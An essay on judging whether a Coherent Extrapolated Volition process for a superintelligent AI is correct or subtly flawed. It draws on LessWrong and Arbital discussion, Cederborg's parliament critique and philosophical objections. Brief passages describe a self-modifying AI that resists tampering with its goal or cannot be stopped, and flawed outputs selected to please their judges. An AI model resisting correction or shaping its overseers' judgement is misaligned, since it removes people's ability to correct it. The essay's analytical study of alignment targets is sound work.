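# How to tell whether a Coherent Extrapolated Volition process is correct or subtly flawed

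## The proposal and the question of hidden bugs

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to determine humanity's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) argues that such an AI should act on what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky opposed the alternative of giving the AI a short list of moral principles to obey. He thought the people who wrote the list would be no wiser than anyone else, and that an AI enforcing it would make their mistakes permanent.

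The idea is still under discussion on LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of the argument. Its wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists posts as recent as April 2026. Some writers now use the term loosely for whatever an idealised version of a single person would want. Yudkowsky originally used it for what an idealised humanity would want collectively, and his proposal includes a machine that acts on the result.

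That machine has to compute the result somehow, and whatever computes it can have bugs.

### Fred and the diamond

Fred faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, and the person who wants to help him knows this. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Fred wants box B in this sense because he would be disappointed on opening A, would later wish he had picked B, wanted the box with the diamond all along, and would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all favour the same box here. Whether they still agree in harder cases is part of the question of what "correct" means for CEV.

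The case is easy because learning about box B would barely change Fred. Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI (an AI that reliably does what is good for people) should look like. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of those future selves. Some of his present wishes are still relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with them.

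Someone has to define a procedure for getting from the real Fred to the Fred who could answer. It would take in facts about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, and return what he would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic", and forum writers sometimes call it an "extractor", but "extrapolation process" is a plainer name. Yudkowsky warns that calling something an extrapolation process does not make it one. A programmer could give that name to a program that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and infers his wishes from the waving leaves. That error is obvious, but a process that modelled Fred well and went wrong at one step would be much harder to catch.

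The clauses of the definition specify which changes the process should make to the people it models. "Knew more" covers the diamond case. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or a better brain. For example, someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky also includes a clause about being "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. Examining his mind shows that his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With the hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at his plan, so the process leaves the murder out of his volition. "Had grown up farther together" requires the process to try to predict how people would change one another's minds, instead of modelling each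 person as if they had matured alone.

"Coherent" means that the machine acts where billions of people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. In a remark reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated volition that are coherent, not that anyone's will be. His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, extrapolated, might want not to become paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

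Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, to describe how well an extrapolation has gone: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available answer is that a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, they would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

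Spread and muddle give some warning of trouble. If either grows too large, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down. Distance gives no warning, because a wish can be far from anything people now understand and still be exactly what they would want. He did suggest giving humanity's distant future selves much more power to forbid things than to require them. An 80% chance that those selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons no one today could follow, would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop people destroying it. In the same essay, though, he moved these rules out of the core of the proposal because he feared they would make early mistakes too hard to undo. He allowed them into the first version only on conditions, so the process could still give strange instructions.

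### Why the launch may be final

The programmers would write only the first extrapolation process, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. Its main job is to find out what humanity would want in its place, which could be a better extrapolation process, a constitution, or perhaps no AI at all. He therefore thinks the programmers need not get it exactly right. It must still be well defined, and good enough to answer extremely complicated questions, before any rewriting begins.

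All this would run on a seed AI, which improves its own design and uses each improvement to make the next. Muehlhauser and Helm summarise a view common among researchers on the subject, that such a system could become too powerful for people to stop it from achieving its goals, which would be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. A mistake in the goal would then tend to last, because correcting it from outside would mean defeating the machine. As Yudkowsky observes, a self-modifying machine that maximises a fixed quantity will not let anyone tamper with that quantity.

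CEV gives a second, deliberate reason for finality. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers who adjusted a running CEV until they liked the results would be taking over the world, so he forbids it. They may switch the AI off or refuse to start it. But he expects there to be a last decision, after which the AI is "irrevocably in motion" and its makers have no special role. They have to do any checking before that decision.

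Yudkowsky has since become more cautious about timing. On Arbital he describes CEV as a goal for a project's second AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", a system limited to specific jobs, which would get humanity out of immediate danger. He thinks it improbable that anyone would get CEV right the first time they built a machine smarter than people. The delay would give the builders more time and better tools, but at launch they would still have to know whether their process computes CEV.

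### TheOtherDave's question

*Two questions about CEV that worry me*, a short post by the user cousin_it, appeared on 23 December 2010 and drew more than 140 comments, according to the index of posts at LessWrong (2010). It asked whether changes in human values over history are progress or mere drift, and why anyone would sincerely build an AI to fulfil a volition other than their own. In the comments, a user called TheOtherDave raised the question of bugs, which had confused them since they first encountered the theory. Since the process may return results that no individual actually wants, they asked how anyone could tell a real CEV extractor from a program that was meant to be one but produces something else because of a couple of subtle bugs.

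TheOtherDave imagined someone reading the finished output and hesitantly concluding that the AI is going to make everyone walk around with watermelons on their feet. The seed AI confirms this and explains that humans really would want it if they had enough time to think together about their footwear. The reader accepts this answer.

It is a joke, but the reader really couldn't tell whether the process had discovered a surprising truth about humanity or made an arithmetic error, because the explanation would be the same either way. "You would want this if you had thought about it longer" fits any output. The reader also can't object that they don't want the result now, because by accepting CEV they have already conceded that present wishes are not the standard.

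Others in cousin_it's thread raised nearly the same difficulty. David_Gerard asked everyone who knew their own utility function (a numerical ranking of all outcomes by how much one wants them) to raise their hands, and then asked how they knew it was right. DanArmak asked what ruled out a CEV containing something that everyone now alive would consciously find hateful. Yudkowsky made the related point that the AI would not have to be able to calculate CEV before it became superintelligent, but that people must first supply a complete question to which CEV is the answer. If he is right, the most worrying bugs are in the question, because a superintelligence could make no errors and still give a precise answer to a slightly different question from the one people meant to ask.

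TheOtherDave anticipated two replies. One is that humanity's CEV might be something people could not have thought of but everyone would find obvious once they saw it. The other is that it might have some other unique property, in which case somebody should name the property and explain how to test for it. If neither reply holds, TheOtherDave saw no reason to believe that switching the AI on was at all safe.

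No one gave a direct explanation. After reading some later discussions, TheOtherDave offered a guess, held at 20 to 40% confidence, about what CEV's supporters must be thinking. They might believe that a perfect Friendly AI would be so valuable that even a tiny flaw would be an enormous loss. Testing can reduce the number of defects in a program but can't show that none are left. On this view testing is therefore irrelevant, and the builders must develop the process in a way that lets them know it is correct. They should then trust its account of what people want over their own, which is demonstrably unreliable. If the answer is watermelons, they should accept them and be grateful. TheOtherDave added that this was an attempt to understand the view, not to defend it.

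Yudkowsky himself voices a related suspicion on Arbital. He writes that a project that took a dozen tries at defining CEV would probably end up with the first version whose remaining flaws were all hidden, rather than a version without flaws.

### The worry as an argument

The worry in the forum comment depends on the idea of a discriminating test, a test whose result is much more likely if the process is correct than if it is flawed, or the reverse. With the comment's implicit steps spelled out, the argument is as follows.

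1. A correct output may be something that nobody now wants.
2. So people's reactions to the output do not separate a correct process from a flawed one.
3. Nobody knows of another discriminating test.
4. Without such a test, or some substitute for it, nobody can be justifiably confident that the process is correct.
5. Without justified confidence, nobody should switch the AI on.

Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, insists on step 1. He writes, "Something about humanity's post-Singularity future will horrify us," and takes the horror as a sign of improvement. ("Singularity" is his word for the arrival of minds greater than human.) He compares us to an American of 1800 who gets to see the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there.

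Step 2 is a stronger claim than step 1 and does not follow from it automatically. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that people would recoil from a correct output 60% of the time and from a flawed one 90% of the time. Someone who began at even odds and saw people recoil should still give the process a 40% chance of being correct. If people approved instead, the chance would rise to 80%. Reactions would then be some evidence, though hardly enough to stake the future on. They become worthless only as the two rates approach each other, and how close the rates are depends on what people are like and what sort of bugs the process has.

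The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that nothing can replace the missing test. Most of the replies people have made, or could make, dispute that premise or one of the numbered steps.

Step 1 would not apply to a modest version of CEV. Yudkowsky guesses at one point that humanity would want only "emergency first aid" from the machine, on matters where nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes plainly agree. Such an output might contain little that anyone now objects to.

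People who expect the right answer to be obvious once shown reject step 2. They think people's reactions to the output would distinguish a correct process from a flawed one, even though nobody wanted that output beforehand. The proposal to appoint a Last Judge, who looks at the predicted outcome before launch and may only approve or stop it, also depends on rejecting step 2, but it relies on the reaction of one well-chosen person instead of everybody's.

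Partial tests are one way to deny step 3. They check for things that any correct process must get right, which doesn't require knowing what humanity's CEV contains. A process that gives Fred box A fails, whatever its other outputs are. Having other AIs do the checking is another way to deny step 3, since a better checker might find a test that distinguishes a correct process from a flawed one even if people have not. Yudkowsky leans this way when he says that nobody should irrevocably start a Friendly AI before verifying that it is significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly.

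Proof challenges the unstated premise but none of the five steps. If the builders can write down exactly what the program is supposed to compute, and then prove that it computes that, they can use the proof in place of a test. Self-repair challenges the standard set in step 4. If the initial dynamic can find and fix its own errors, the builders don't need to be confident that it is correct, only that it is good enough to get itself corrected.

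Someone can accept every earlier step and still reject step 5, because whether to launch under doubt depends on what would happen otherwise. TheOtherDave made this point elsewhere in cousin_it's thread. TheOtherDave would have enthusiastically supported a superhuman AI that served only Yudkowsky's considered preferences if no better alternative was likely to arrive in time, and saw no reason to expect that such an AI would leave TheOtherDave worse off than the world as it was.

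## What it would mean for the process to be correct

A program has a bug when it departs from some standard. A payroll program that pays a clerk twice, for example, departs from the salary in the clerk's contract, which anyone can look up. Nobody has a comparable document for what humanity would want after extrapolation. An extrapolation process can also depart from several different standards, and a programmer who checks for only one kind of departure may miss the others.

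### Three kinds of error, and a result that only looks like one

The simplest error is code that does not match its specification, the exact statement of what a program is supposed to compute. Suppose the specification requires the process to give muddled wishes less weight, but a programmer gets a sign wrong and the code gives them more. A colleague could find this mistake by comparing the code with the specification line by line, without knowing anything about what humanity wants.

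The specification can also be wrong, because the builders did not foresee what it implied. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the initial dynamic "works as designed, but not as planned", and his discussion of infants supplies an example. The builders might decide that the AI should give each individual whatever their own extrapolated self would want. But a six-month-old has no notion that babies are supposed to grow into adults. That expectation is found only in the baby's genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might follow the specification throughout and still turn the baby into a hugely capable infant that never grew up in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky thinks this would be taking a philosophical principle to a disastrous conclusion, though he allows that a civilisation of the far future might see nothing wrong with it.

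Even a well-specified and well-coded process can fail if its model of the people it extrapolates is wrong. If a brain scan missed Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing, for example, the process might conclude that he would still want Steve dead after reflection. Yudkowsky notes that a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so the builders might forbid the process to run one. He worries that this restriction could bias the results, especially on moral questions such as which simulations count as conscious. Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI* considers a case where the whole extrapolation procedure rests on an unexamined and false assumption about what type of thing a human mind is, so even an extrapolated person with a veto fails to stop the launch.

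Finally, the process may work correctly and still produce a result people hate. Yudkowsky wants it to discover practices that seem harmless now but that people will later see as crimes, as they now see slavery. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A CEV that abolished schools would anger many parents, but it might still be right about what they would want if they knew more.

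A process is correct if it computes CEV, which does not guarantee that the result is good. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people would care about fairness once extrapolated. The other 80% might then pass a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it, but refused to add a rule against it because he thought programmers who adjust CEV until it comes out "right" may as well abandon it.

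These cases can look alike to someone who dislikes the output. When a reader asked what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky listed several possible explanations for a disagreement of his own. There might be reasons he had not realised, his extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's, or he might be an ornery person who would find fault with anything. The extrapolation might also have turned out wrong, or a different initial dynamic might have worked out differently. Only a wrong extrapolation or a badly chosen initial dynamic would be a fault in the machine, and he could not tell from his dislike of the result whether either had occurred.

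### Verification, validation and the potted plant

Engineers use "verification" for checking a program against its specification and "validation" for checking that it does what people need. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, apply both terms to AI systems that are supposed to respect human values. Verification checks that the implementation correctly incorporates those values, as set out in clearly defined requirements, and validation checks that the system's decisions agree with people's values. Verification would catch the sign error but would pass the AI that produces permanent infants, because that AI does what its specification says. Only validation could detect the problem.

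Yudkowsky's potted plant is an extreme case of the same thing. A program that reads Fred's wishes off the plant's waving leaves could provably decode every leaf exactly as specified. Yudkowsky faults it because Fred would object. This amounts to validation with Fred as the judge, and it works because Fred can see that a plant has nothing to do with what he believes or cares about.

Both checks are harder for CEV than for ordinary software. Verification needs a detailed specification, which Tzeng and Dignum think is hard to write for human values, since these depend on context and on one another. For example, if a factory pollutes its region but also brings it jobs, one person may defend it and another condemn it, both citing the good of the community. An instruction to promote the good of the community would not specify whether a program should support the factory or oppose it.

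The wording of CEV has the same problem. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden, so the builders might have to teach these ideas to the AI instead of writing them out. Yudkowsky pictures CEV running on top of a system that does what its makers know they mean, which runs on top of a system that learns goals. Unless someone writes a complete formal specification of CEV, there would be nothing to check the code against, and it might be impossible to tell whether a failure came from the code or the specification.

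Validation of ordinary software can end with the customer trying the program and saying whether it does the job. For CEV, the customer would be humanity as it would be after extrapolation, and nobody can consult those people without running some extrapolation process. Yudkowsky does give the process a definite target. He says that in principle it approximates what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you sit down and think for a year, and watched what your opinion became after fifty years of growing up. He wants the builders to pose the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of simple fact. If they managed that, a bug would be a departure from that fact, even though no one could run the experiment to check. Tzeng and Dignum warn that real-world validation may take several years even for much less ambitious systems, and they list what "correct"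 alignment looks like among the field's open challenges.

### The flaw in the parliament

Cederborg found a specification error in a version of CEV that Arbital had described since 2016. This version used a parliament to settle disagreements between people. Nick Bostrom had proposed the parliament for someone undecided between ethical theories that share no common scale. Delegates represent each theory, bargain with one another, and can use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. Applied to people, this bargaining seemed to protect minorities with strong convictions. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that cared intensely about animals should be able to win protection for them.

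Bargaining needs a baseline, meaning what each party can expect if there is no deal. In Bostrom's original proposal, the baseline is a lottery in which every delegate has a chance of becoming dictator. Nobody holds the lottery, but the delegates bargain as if it might happen, and this determines how much each can demand from the others.

Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer. If one of the other 99% became dictator, your life would be better by at most 1 unit, compared with there being nothing at all. If one of the hostile 1% did, it would be worse by 100. Your expected result from the lottery is then, at best,

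0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so you would accept a deal that gave you nothing but removed the chance of hell. The hostile 1% can offer you this deal by agreeing to do no harm in return for using all the resources of the future as they like.

The conclusion doesn't depend on these exact figures. Let p be the hostile fraction, and let h be the harm a hostile dictator can do for each unit of good that anyone else could do. The lottery is worth (1 − p) − ph to everybody else, which is negative when p exceeds 1/(1 + h). This threshold is just under 1% if h is 100, and about 0.1% if h is 1,000. A hostile group below this threshold still has a great deal of power. If p were 0.5% and h were 100, the lottery would be worth 0.495 to the rest, so the hostile group could demand about half of everything.

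Someone could reasonably dispute the size of h. If the worst possible outcome were only as bad as the best is good, a hostile 1% could extract at most about 2% of the future. But if the builders wrote such a limit on h into the process, they would be deciding for everyone how much worse than death a hell can be, which the process is supposed to learn from people.

The hostility also has to be sincere. If a delegate threatened harm only as a tactic, the person they represent would not want to carry it out as dictator, so the lottery would give the threat no force. In Cederborg's example, fanatics hold the moral belief that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. The heretics' delegates vote for a lesser punishment of the people they represent, because they fear what an AI could devise if the fanatics got everything they wanted.

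Cederborg discovered this without a prototype, by assuming that the hard parts had gone well and the AI had found a utility function for each person that perfectly represents what that person wants. Any disaster that remains must come from the rule for combining those wants. In the parliament, it comes from the lottery. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies the same method to a design that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance before adding them up. That design has its own problem, which appears only when the rule compares different people and an AI acts on the result. Cederborg and Chi call this kind of work Alignment Target Analysis, and they reported that no research project was dedicated to it.

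Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, he called it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the point, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that trying to implement it was probably a bad move for ordinary humans anyway, even with a long time to deliberate. Yudkowsky had invented CEV and written the page describing the parliament, which by then had been public for about seven years. A proof that the code matched the specification would not have helped, because the lottery was part of the specification.

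Repairing the flaw raises the question of what the process should be faithful to. Cederborg suggests that the AI should ignore any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics then lose their leverage. But suppose that everyone except Dave wants Dave to stop being someone who likes cracking his knuckles. They all feel equally strongly, and they disagree about nothing else. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, and an AI with Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that the rule is incompatible with doing what humanity wants as a group, and favours the rule. On that view, the parliament's real flaw is that it aims at a group's wishes at all, whereas Yudkowsky, in his note, attributes the flaw to the choice of baseline.

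### Whether there is one right answer

All this assumes that there is a single fact about what Fred would want, which a process can get right or wrong. Cederborg disagrees in a post about the Last Judge, arguing that there are many possible mappings from a person to an extrapolated person and that none of them is "objectively correct". On this view, a cleverer AI would not help, because there is no correct mapping for it to find.

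Extrapolating Fred means choosing what order he learns things in, who teaches him and how long he thinks. A Fred who read history first might never become the Fred who read physics first, and a year of thought might leave him with different opinions from fifty years of it. Yudkowsky leaves some of these choices to the people being extrapolated, since CEV is supposed to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But the process needs some way of extrapolating Fred before it can ask how he would wish to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a nonsense word, "flongy", whose meaning nobody can find out by consulting a flongier self. The process can start by having Fred know more and think faster, since neither depends on a definition of wisdom. It can then work out what this better-informed Fred would mean by wisdom, ask again using that definition, and repeat until the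 answers stop changing. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions may lead to different final answers.

The difficulty is worse for humanity than for Fred, who exists before anyone extrapolates him and can at least object if the result misrepresents him. Cederborg points out that billions of people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements, have no wish as a group until somebody picks a rule for combining their wishes. The parliament and equal variance are two such rules, and they can give the group quite different wishes.

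Philosophers have argued about similar problems in ideal-advisor theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions how anyone could be fully informed about all the lives open to them. The advisor may have to live a life to know what it is like, but someone who remembers wide experience may be unable to know what a sheltered life is like for the person leading it. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that each life shapes the point of view from which a person judges. An advisor who had experienced all of these lives might have no single point of view, or one so foreign to you that you would have no reason to take their advice.

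Sobel also worries that such an advisor would see your ordinary life as you might see life after a terrible brain injury, and would want you dead for your own sake. A commenter on Arbital proposes giving the advisor only the knowledge and skills that you could acquire yourself with enough time and resources, so that the advisor would think you misinformed instead of hopeless. This may well work, but the commenter rejected one mapping in favor of another because its answer was unacceptable, which is hard to reconcile with using the mapping to determine what is acceptable.

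David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions why we should consult an improved self at all. People usually trust better-informed judges because they are more likely to be right about something that does not depend on the judges. If Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, a better-informed Fred picks box B because the diamond is there. But if Fred's true values are whatever an improved Fred would want, the improvement does not bring him closer to any independent truth, and it is unclear why these particular changes count as improvements.

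Yudkowsky gives a partial answer on Arbital, where he identifies what is right, for a given person speaking at a given time, with the extrapolated volition of that person's brain. The brain is a definite thing, so a program can get its extrapolation wrong much as it can get a sum wrong. This gives a single standard only if the brain and the rules of extrapolation together determine one result. Joe Carlsmith doubts that they do. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), he argues that equally reasonable ways of idealising a person could lead to different values, and that nothing in the person's present attitudes would make one of them authoritative. At some point the person may have to choose among them rather than discover which is right.

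Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, go further and reject the hope of agreement between people. They think CEV relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They would drop the convergence axiom, partly because some disagreements seem to survive any amount of education, information and time to think.

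Arbital recommends CEV by analogy with two scientists who hold wildly different beliefs about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise, but both could agree to give an AI sound rules of inference and let it work out the mass. This makes sense when the question has an answer. Leibo and colleagues see no good reason to assume that questions of value have one, and would rather ask how people who go on disagreeing can live together.

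The evidence from Leibo and colleagues concerns people as they are now, so it cannot show what people would think after fifty more years of growing up with a superintelligence's knowledge. People might still converge under those conditions. CEV also does not require them to agree about everything, because the AI is supposed to act only where their extrapolated wishes cohere. If Leibo and colleagues are right, a correct process might do very little.

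### A region with vague edges

These objections make it doubtful that there is a unique correct extrapolation, but they don't make all extrapolations equally good. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, so there is no single topping the person "really" wants most. A helper could still let them choose from all three at once, work out which slice they would enjoy most, ask what they would want after learning that their preferences run in a circle, or just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned and leave the topping to them. These all seem reasonable. It would seem unreasonable to refuse to deal with the person, to serve green peppers because the helper likes them, or to serve pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best.

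Correctness for CEV could be a region of acceptable answers with vague edges. In 2004, Yudkowsky was content with the possibility of several self-consistent endpoints, each best by its own standard, as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". Turning people into paperclips would fall outside the region wherever its edges were drawn. Arbital says that if an algorithm found no coherent sense in which people want not to be turned into paperclips, the result would be suspicious, and the builders had perhaps picked a silly way to construe somebody's volition.

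The critics also accept that an answer can be wrong. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that humans share a deep core of values, but they deny that "anything goes" and point out that extreme acts such as war crimes are widely condemned. Cederborg grants that someone who hated all humans would see no flaw in the parliament, but expects most people to regard its outcome as a disaster.

If correctness is a region of acceptable answers, a bug that moves the output from one acceptable answer to another does not make the process incorrect, although the two answers might feel very different to the people living with them. The harmful bugs are those that move the output outside the region, and they are hard to identify when the boundary is vague. Paperclips are easy to rule out because people already object to them and would still object if they knew more. Nobody can say as confidently whether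 a world of people with watermelons on their feet lies outside the region or well within it.

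## Whether people would recognise the right answer

If people could recognise a good answer when they saw it, nobody would need to know in advance where the region of acceptable answers ends. TheOtherDave raised this possibility in cousin_it's thread, imagining that everyone would nod and say "Of course!" If this recognition view is right, the builders can tell a correct process from a subtly flawed one by showing people the output and seeing whether they react that way.

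### Finding an answer and knowing a good one

People are often much better at judging answers than at finding them. A crossword solver may spend an hour stuck on a clue, then recognise the answer as soon as somebody says it. AI developers already exploit this difference. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) cites a program that learned to do a backflip from a thousand human judgements about which of two attempts looked more like one. The judges did not need to be able to do a backflip themselves.

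In a later exchange on LessWrong, one user defended the recognition view by arguing that people only think of options that resemble things they have already seen. A more intelligent machine, in this user's view, could search more widely and find plans that nobody would have invented but everybody would prefer. The user said that no one 10,000 years ago could have predicted bread, beer or cars, yet people now like all of them. The user also thought that life extension and marrying for love were hard to come up with but easy to evaluate.

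The other user in the exchange had wondered for years how anyone would know they had built the process properly, and asked why we should expect an unaltered person to endorse what it proposed. To this user, what people endorse, what they desire and what they "actually want" in CEV's sense did not seem consistent enough for that. Suppose that set A contains the plans that would best fulfil people's values if carried out, and set B contains the plans that people would endorse after hearing an explanation. The user was willing to believe that the sets overlap. But a process that computes CEV selects plans from A, and its definition doesn't require them to be in B as well.

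The historical examples don't show that people would recognise the right answer. The people who like bread and cars grew up with them, and the list leaves out every invention that people never came to like. The recognition view requires that a hunter-gatherer of 10,000 years ago would approve of the modern world as a whole after someone explained it to them. Also, unlike the crossword solver and the backflip judge, judges of CEV don't already know what a right answer has to be like.

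The sceptic imagined how real people would respond to a perfectly correct output. Some would love it, and some would hate it. Others would find that it lacked something they hold sacred but defer to the computer, quibble over trivial details, or show no interest. It is hard to say whether such a mixed response would count as a pass. The defender proposed applying the standard for sexual consent, which requires active enthusiasm and treats quiet acquiescence as a strong sign to stop. This rule is clear, but a correct process might well fail it. The more a process lets the people it models reflect, the more of their foolish wishes it drops, and the less likely the real people are to recognise the result as their own.

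### How far away the answer is

Whether people would recognise the right answer depends largely on distance, meaning how hard the answer would be to explain to them. At short distance, they would recognise it. Fred asks for box B as soon as he hears that the diamond is there, and every other sign of what he wants agrees. In extreme and unprecedented situations, the signs may conflict. According to a discussion of *Why we need a theory of human values*, what people choose, what they say they want, what they regret and what CEV implies could all point in different directions. People's recognition of an answer would then be only one sign among several of what they want.

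Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. If builders imposed the same rule on an AI, they could fairly test its extrapolations by whether people recognise them as right, but they would lose much of what CEV is for. For example, Fred on his way to kill Steve would not readily agree that he doesn't really want to, so the AI could not extrapolate his wishes that far.

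Yudkowsky classes Fred's wish not to kill Steve as medium distance. The builders could try to provide the education people need before they accept such a wish. If the AI taught them, an error in the extrapolation process might get into the lessons, and the students could come to agree with the process because it had taught them to. Human teachers would avoid this problem, provided they understood the subject well enough to teach it. Their graduates would be quite valuable evidence, because the process predicts what people would want if they knew more, and the graduates would know more. But they would have only a few years of education, and the process might extrapolate much further.

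A long-distance wish would baffle people without outraging them, so they would not recognise it as right and might not be horrified by it either. Yudkowsky could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. People could then judge the reason instead of the output. But the seed AI in TheOtherDave's story also gave a comprehensible reason for the watermelons, and it could have given the same reason for any other output.

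People who try to describe good futures run into the same difficulty. *Visualizing Utopia*, on the blog Cold Takes, arranges possible utopias along a spectrum. One end is today's world with a few definite improvements, which sounds clearly better but not inspiring. The other end is a world that isn't meant to resemble ours, which sounds more perfect but also more frightening. According to the post, probably no single point on the spectrum will sound very satisfying.

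### The American of 1800

Yudkowsky imagines an American of 1800 seeing the country as it is in 2000, to show that real improvement can cause this kind of fright. The visitor would be shocked by interracial marriage, films and music videos. The visitor would also find that federal law makes every state treat black people as people, an opinion once held by only a few white people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and he expects a good future to put us in the visitor's position. He suggests that people might abandon private property, or that everyone might have their mind transferred to a computer whether they like it or not. Some of his other examples are serious crimes today.

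He returned to the idea in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), this time with Benjamin Franklin as the visitor. Franklin was probably intelligent and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved since the eighteenth century, but Yudkowsky thinks he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened by our world. We can think of reasons why Franklin should find it acceptable, but he might not agree.

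The comparison is persuasive partly because the people making it live in 2000 or later and approve of their own values. cousin_it had asked for evidence of moral progress that didn't depend on that approval. The visitor's reactions would also be more mixed than the story suggests. An American of 1800 would surely see at once that it is good for nearly all children to survive to adulthood, but would also be horrified, with some justification, by the hydrogen bomb.

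Yudkowsky doesn't treat horror as a sign of improvement. The vast majority of possible changes make things worse, so very few discomforts come from improvement, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs. But he also tried, as an experiment on himself, to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place, and gave it features that offended him. Its people had no textbooks and thought it rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason that people don't reveal the ending of a film. After a while he began to think that they might be right, and he found the imagined world so seductive that it took serious effort to resist.

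Anyone who thinks people can come to recognise a good future could cite this as a small success, since his shock turned into approval without anyone teaching him. But he could equally have talked himself into approving, and that might have felt the same to him.

### What a reaction is worth

Horror is weaker evidence of a flaw if Yudkowsky is right that even good futures are usually shocking. Suppose, changing the earlier invented figures, that correct outputs horrify people 80% of the time and flawed ones 95%. Horror then lowers the chance that the process is correct from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46%, while a calm reaction raises it to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%.

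The builders would therefore learn almost nothing from people's horror. They would learn a good deal from calm, but people would be calm only about one time in eight.

This changes if something has selected the flawed outputs to please people. Suppose half of them now get a calm reaction. A calm reaction then lowers the chance that an output is correct to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50), or 29%, and a horrified one raises it to 62%. The table adds a third case, which takes literally Yudkowsky's statement that a good future is certain to horrify us.

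| Assumption | Chance the process is correct if people are horrified | Chance if people are calm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs horrify 80% of the time, flawed ones 95% | 46% | 80% |
| Correct outputs horrify 80% of the time, flawed ones 50% because they are selected to please | 62% | 29% |
| Correct outputs always horrify, flawed ones 95% of the time | 51% | 0% |

In the third case, calm would prove that the process was flawed, which is hard to believe. Yudkowsky claims only that *something* in a good future will horrify us, and people can be horrified by one feature of a world but like the rest. A detailed reaction should therefore be more useful to the builders than a single verdict of horror or calm. For example, horror that everybody is dead is better evidence of a flaw than horror at the clothes people wear.

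The builders would not know whether the first or the second row applied to them. Perhaps only some flawed processes produce outputs selected to please people, and those outputs succeed half the time, while outputs from the other flawed processes please people 5% of the time. A calm reaction would stop being evidence of a correct process once the first kind made up a third of all flawed processes, because flawed outputs would then please people 20% of the time, as often as correct ones do.

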